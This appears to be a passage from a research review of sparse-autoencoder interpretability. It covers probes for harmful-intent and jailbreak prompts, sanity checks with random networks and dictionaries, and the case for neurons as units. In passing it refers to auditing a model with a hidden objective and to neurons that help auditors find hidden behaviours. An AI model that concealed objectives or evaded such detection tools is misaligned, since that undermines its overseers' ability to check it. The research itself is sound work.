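A probe can learn misleading cues that fail when the data shifts. If all the harmful prompts in a training set happen to end in a full stop, for example, the probe may learn to detect full stops. Researchers expected a probe that used only a handful of sparse autoencoder features to be less prone to this, because those features would capture the few concepts that matter, whereas a dense probe could combine many weak, coincidental correlations.

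### Harmful intent

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of this argument. They trained probes on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. The 4,046 training prompts included jailbreaks that disguise harmful requests, as well as harmful-looking text made innocuous, for instance by asking only for a word count. The main test used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

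The dense probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the new kinds of prompts (guessing scores 0.5). Single features did much worse and could not fit even the training set. Probes with around 20 features fitted it and did well on similar prompts, but they were distinctly worse on the new kinds. The researchers said they had predicted the opposite.

They suspected at first that the original SAEs were the problem, because these had never been trained on the model's own replies in conversations. Training them further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

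Another experiment showed that some of the information is lost in the SAE's reconstructions. The researchers trained dense probes on these reconstructions instead of the original activations. The probes scored less than 0.003 lower on familiar prompts, but on new kinds of prompts they scored 0.048 lower with the original SAE and 0.039 lower with the SAE trained on chat data. The lost information therefore matters mainly for unfamiliar kinds of prompts.

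Smith and colleagues offered several explanations, all devised after they saw the result. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's concepts, or the dictionary may lack some of the concepts it needs. The dictionary may also represent misleading cues as well as it represents real ones, in which case sparsity gives no reason to prefer the real ones. After the result, the researchers were unsure whether even an ideal SAE should have won.

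The comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs because SAE features had helped the researchers clean the data. While inspecting the features that best separated the two classes, the researchers noticed one for question marks and found that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They removed this and other differences in format before the final comparison. Otherwise, the dense probe would presumably have learned these cues too and transferred less well.

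The team decided to set aside fundamental SAE research for now because of several failures, including some in steering, and because it found few clear successes against strong baselines.

### A comparison across 113 datasets

Because a single task can be a poor match for a method, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested SAE probes on 113 classification datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They examined four kinds of difficulty: few examples, very unequal class sizes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. In all four conditions, SAE probes did worse on average than logistic regression, a standard dense probe.

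Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether adding SAE probes to combinations of ordinary methods improves them. SAE probes sometimes did best on individual datasets, but the researchers could not design a combination with them that consistently beat combinations without them. This is a stronger negative result than a low average, because a method with a low average is still useful if someone can predict when it will do best.

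Several apparent advantages also shrank against better baselines:

- **Whole passages.** Taking each feature's highest activation anywhere in a text sometimes beat a dense probe on a single token. It did not systematically beat a probe that learns which tokens to attend to.
- **Bad labels.** One feature predicted whether sentences were grammatical about as accurately as the labels of a well-known dataset, which exposed errors in the labels. Simpler methods could also find poor labels.
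- **Misleading cues.** Reading the text that most activates an ordinary linear probe revealed cues of the kind that Smith and colleagues had found with features.

Two of the researchers had published a more favourable preliminary account some months earlier. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes the new results as "substantially more negative". In steering, by contrast, later work was more favourable to SAEs, as better feature selection made up much of their shortfall in *AxBench*.

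### What the defenders replied

Sam Marks, who had worked on Anthropic's audit of a model with a hidden objective, argued that the DeepMind experiment had tested the wrong claim, namely that classifiers generalize better when they depend on a small set of sensible concepts. He considered this a claim about classification rather than SAEs, because sparse probes might generalize no better than dense ones even if an SAE split activations perfectly into understandable features, with nothing missing.

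This objection is logically sound, because the failure is direct evidence against the argument from sparsity to generalization and only indirect evidence against the features. But the objection was raised after the result, and the DeepMind team, which had worked with SAEs for years, had found the sparsity argument persuasive. Neel Nanda, a member of that team, replied that a large gap suggests the dictionary lacks the right concept, whatever the reason.

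A reader also objected that the model's concept may differ slightly from the benchmark's, so a feature could match the model's concept perfectly and still score below a probe trained on the benchmark's labels. The reader suggested predicting the model's behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a prompt. That would be a fairer test of whether features are the model's units, and features would still have to outperform the same dense probes.

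Marks preferred tasks in which a person reads the features and decides which ones a classifier may use. Marks and other colleagues had earlier used this approach to stop a profession classifier from relying on gender, without using gender labels. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task had been easier than it looked. This weakens the evidence from a similar test in which nested dictionaries separated gender from profession. Searching the training data by meaning was also a good baseline in the hidden-objective audit, which makes the dictionaries' contribution to that success less impressive.

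The two sides ended up with similar views. Another participant in the exchange compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which are useful for suggesting hypotheses but unlikely to recover the directions a model really uses. Marks mostly agreed, and was content to regard SAEs as "fancy clustering" loosely tied to the model's mechanisms. This view is close to the rival hypothesis from the start of this report, that SAEs only pick up clusters of similar text. The probing results therefore weaken the claim that dictionaries contain a crisp and complete list of concepts. They do not affect the discoveries about proteins and headlines, which did not depend on features being accurate detectors.

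### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

A success can't support a theory if it also appears where the theory must be false. A transformer with random weights is such a case, because it has learned no concepts. Bricken and colleagues used a shuffled one-layer model for this comparison in 2023, and Heap and colleagues extended it to random versions of larger transformers in 2025.

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on both random and trained networks, then had a language model describe the features and test the descriptions. The features of random networks scored about as well as those of trained ones, and standard measures of SAE quality were also broadly similar. Heap and colleagues accept that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but argue that one can't tell from the usual averages whether a given dictionary contains any such features.

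The inputs to a random transformer may explain this result. Each token enters as its own vector. The smallest Pythia model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens and activations with 512 entries, so even before training it has roughly 100 token directions per dimension. Only one token direction is present at each position, which makes the input a sparse code in superposition, and random layers can preserve much of it. An SAE feature for the token "span" therefore captures a real property of the text rather than something the model learned. Heap and colleagues suggest this explanation, and also that random layers themselves may create superposition.

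An advocate of SAEs can therefore reply that the method worked on random networks and that only the scores were uninformative. The reply is fair, but it implies that high scores for nameable features are weak evidence. In the invented example that opened this report, nameable features were 1.5 times as likely if the model used sparse features as if it did not. Given these experiments, a ratio close to 1 seems more realistic.

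Méloux and colleagues list several methods besides SAEs that yield plausible explanations of random networks, including probing and even some causal analyses.

Other results survive this control because they depend on training. With shuffled weights, the one-layer model's features no longer predicted which tokens they would promote, no feature of the protein model ESM-2 matched a label in Swiss-Prot, and stable features in GPT-2 largely disappeared. The control also casts little doubt on the Golden Gate Bridge feature, because nothing in a random network would make a photograph of the bridge and a sentence about it produce similar activations.

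### Random dictionaries for a trained model

A random network shows whether a result depends on what the model has learned. It can't show whether the SAE's own training matters. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this by keeping the language model intact and fixing parts of the dictionary at random values:

| Baseline | Random part | What training can still change |
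|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Every feature's direction | When each feature is active and how strongly |
| Frozen encoder | The weights that decide what activates a feature | The activation threshold and the feature's direction |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Every feature's starting direction | Everything, but directions must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their start |

They trained these on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B with 73,728 features and 500 million tokens, and gave ordinary SAEs the same data in the same order. The headline comparison was:

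| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts with few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model's behaviour | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures cannot show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The result for edits is the most damaging of the four because researchers had treated causal effects as a stricter test than descriptions.

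The soft-frozen baseline is less random than it sounds, however, because its rule leaves a feature plenty of room to move towards a useful direction. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random start can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a target at right angles to that start. A typical target in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.1 with the nearest of 73,728 purely random directions. Korznikov and colleagues chose this rule because they had noticed that ordinary SAEs stop improving while their directions are still near their starting points. This may help explain why dictionaries with different random seeds disagree so much.

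In the other two baselines, training still adapts half of the dictionary to the model. A random encoder direction with a high threshold activates only on vectors that point in roughly the same direction. In a trained model, those vectors probably come from similar passages, and a person could often name what the passages have in common. The control shows that the apparent quality comes largely from structure in the model's own activations and only a little from finding one particular set of directions.

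The same researchers also tested SAEs on artificial data with a known answer. They built vectors with 100 entries from 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 entries. When all features were equally common, an SAE of the TopK type recovered 99.9% of them. Three other recent types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost nothing. One of them, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, the results were:

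| Type | Variance explained | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 71% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and nested | 71% | 7–9% |

All four found mainly the most common features. This limits what one can infer from Conjecture's 2022 success, when SAEs recovered nearly all the features in artificial data that had only twice as many features as dimensions. With 32 times as many features as dimensions, an SAE could reconstruct the data well without finding the right features.

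The artificial data were harder than real activations in one way, because the active features interfered with each other more. If 20 features with random directions are active at strength 1 in 100 dimensions, the others shift the measured strength of any one feature by about 0.44 on average. With 80 to 320 active features in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the range Korznikov and colleagues used for their real SAEs, the shift is 0.19 to 0.37. Recovery may therefore be easier in a language model, though nobody can check it there in the same way.

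This control most weakens the earlier successes in description scores and steering, because both results were nearly the same with a partly random dictionary. SAE training may also contribute less to features that respond to images. The trained model must bring the picture and the text together, but a random encoder might pick up the combined cluster too. The prediction of missing curve detectors holds up better because researchers had specified the missing orientations four years earlier, though an SAE with a frozen encoder would still be a useful comparison. The hypotheses about headlines also hold up, because people tested them on new texts without relying on the features.

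### Neurons as the rival unit

All of this work assumed that neurons are the wrong unit of analysis. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues supported that assumption when they found that 82% of the features they sampled from Claude 3 Sonnet had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in an earlier layer.

This doesn't show that the neurons are hard to interpret, because perfectly clean neurons can also produce low correlations:

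- **A feature may add up several neurons.** If *n* independent neurons contribute equally, each has a correlation of 1/√*n* with the sum. With 12 or more neurons, that is below 0.3.
- **A feature may cover a small part of a neuron's job.** Suppose a neuron responds to all cars and a feature only to one make, which accounts for a share *s* of the neuron's activations. If both are rare and simply on or off, the correlation is about √*s*, which is below 0.3 when *s* is less than 9%.

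Feature splitting makes the car example likely in a dictionary with a million entries. The 82% figure therefore shows that features and neurons divide the model's activity differently, but not which division is better.

Cammarata argued in October 2026 that the evidence against neurons had been misread from the start. That evidence included the InceptionV1 circuit that introduced the idea of superposition. In it, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, where it was apparently stored for later use. Cammarata, who found the circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now reports that nothing later in the network reads that combination, and knows of no other published example.

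For Qwen3-32B, Cammarata went through neurons and judged whether the things that activate each pole belong together. Roughly 90% had one main role, about 7% had two related roles, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. Some of the change comes from better models and tools, and some from a broader idea of what belongs together. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls such growth recursive generalization and counts the results as related. A rater who saw only the neuron's final state might have called it polysemantic.

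Shone and Dunlap reduced this element of judgment by measuring what neurons write. An active neuron adds a fixed vector **w**, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. To see what the vector means, they used the J-lens, a technique that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In simplified form, it computes

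$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{w}\,J_\ell\,W_{\text{unembed}}$$

The matrix *J*_ℓ describes how a small change at layer ℓ alters the final layer on average over many texts, and *W*_unembed turns the result into a score for every token. This extends the formula Bricken and colleagues used for the one-layer model by adding *J*_ℓ to represent the layers in between.

The choice of measurement matters. For example, an automated description of the neuron that adds "John", based on the text that activates it, doesn't mention "John". Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts did depend on many neurons at once, as earlier researchers had said, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. Shone and Dunlap's figure of 1% or fewer for unrelated concepts applies only to what the lens can read,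 which is content the model could put into words. A neuron that helps track brackets, for instance, might do two jobs without the lens revealing either.

In the companion study on sparsity, Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each token, and the loss of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rose by only 2.9%. The 92.2% figure left out the neurons of one expert that is always on. When inneratom-ai included them, it found that the model had kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%.

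inneratom-ai also found that part of the apparent cleanness in two other mixture-of-experts models comes from the router. Expert neurons look selective because they only receive certain tokens, and sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective. This strengthens the earlier doubt about the 2022 forecast that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition, since the test that confirmed it had the same weakness.

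testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raised a broader concern. People want interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations nobody has tested, so a neuron that looks clean on ordinary text may not be reassuring.

### Whether clean neurons contradict superposition

The single on-off neuron of 2023 was polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes another way this can happen, when features don't line up with neurons. For example, if two features in a space of two neurons point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, yet there are only as many features as dimensions. The superposition hypothesis is weaker than its usual reading, which is that neurons mix concepts arbitrarily and researchers must separate them before studying anything.

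The neuron studies mostly contradict the usual reading. If nearly every neuron serves a single function, researchers can study MLP layers without a dictionary, and the observation that first motivated the superposition hypothesis no longer supports it. But these neurons are in MLP layers, while the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 describe the residual stream, which must carry the output of all the layers in far fewer dimensions.

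Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this division between the residual stream and the neurons. Linsefors thinks the residual stream stores extra features in nearly perpendicular directions because it needs compression more than the neurons do, and that doing the same among the neurons would create too much interference.

Shone and Dunlap's findings even lend this some support. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in their "John" example, has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, or 458,752 in all. Each neuron writes its own direction into a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, which makes 112 directions per dimension. If these directions keep their meaning from layer to layer and even a small fraction of them have distinct meanings, the residual stream holds more concepts than dimensions. But many neurons may write nearly the same thing, and nobody has yet counted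 the distinct meanings.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* poses a more immediate, practical challenge to SAEs. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they write, with no further training. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering and auditing had been two of the most visible successes of dictionaries, but neither now requires a dictionary. The results have less bearing on the missing curve detectors, which filled gaps left by InceptionV1's individual neurons.

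No one has independently checked Cammarata's 90% figure yet, but inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test it. The study would show how much of the figure depends on who decides whether two jobs are related.
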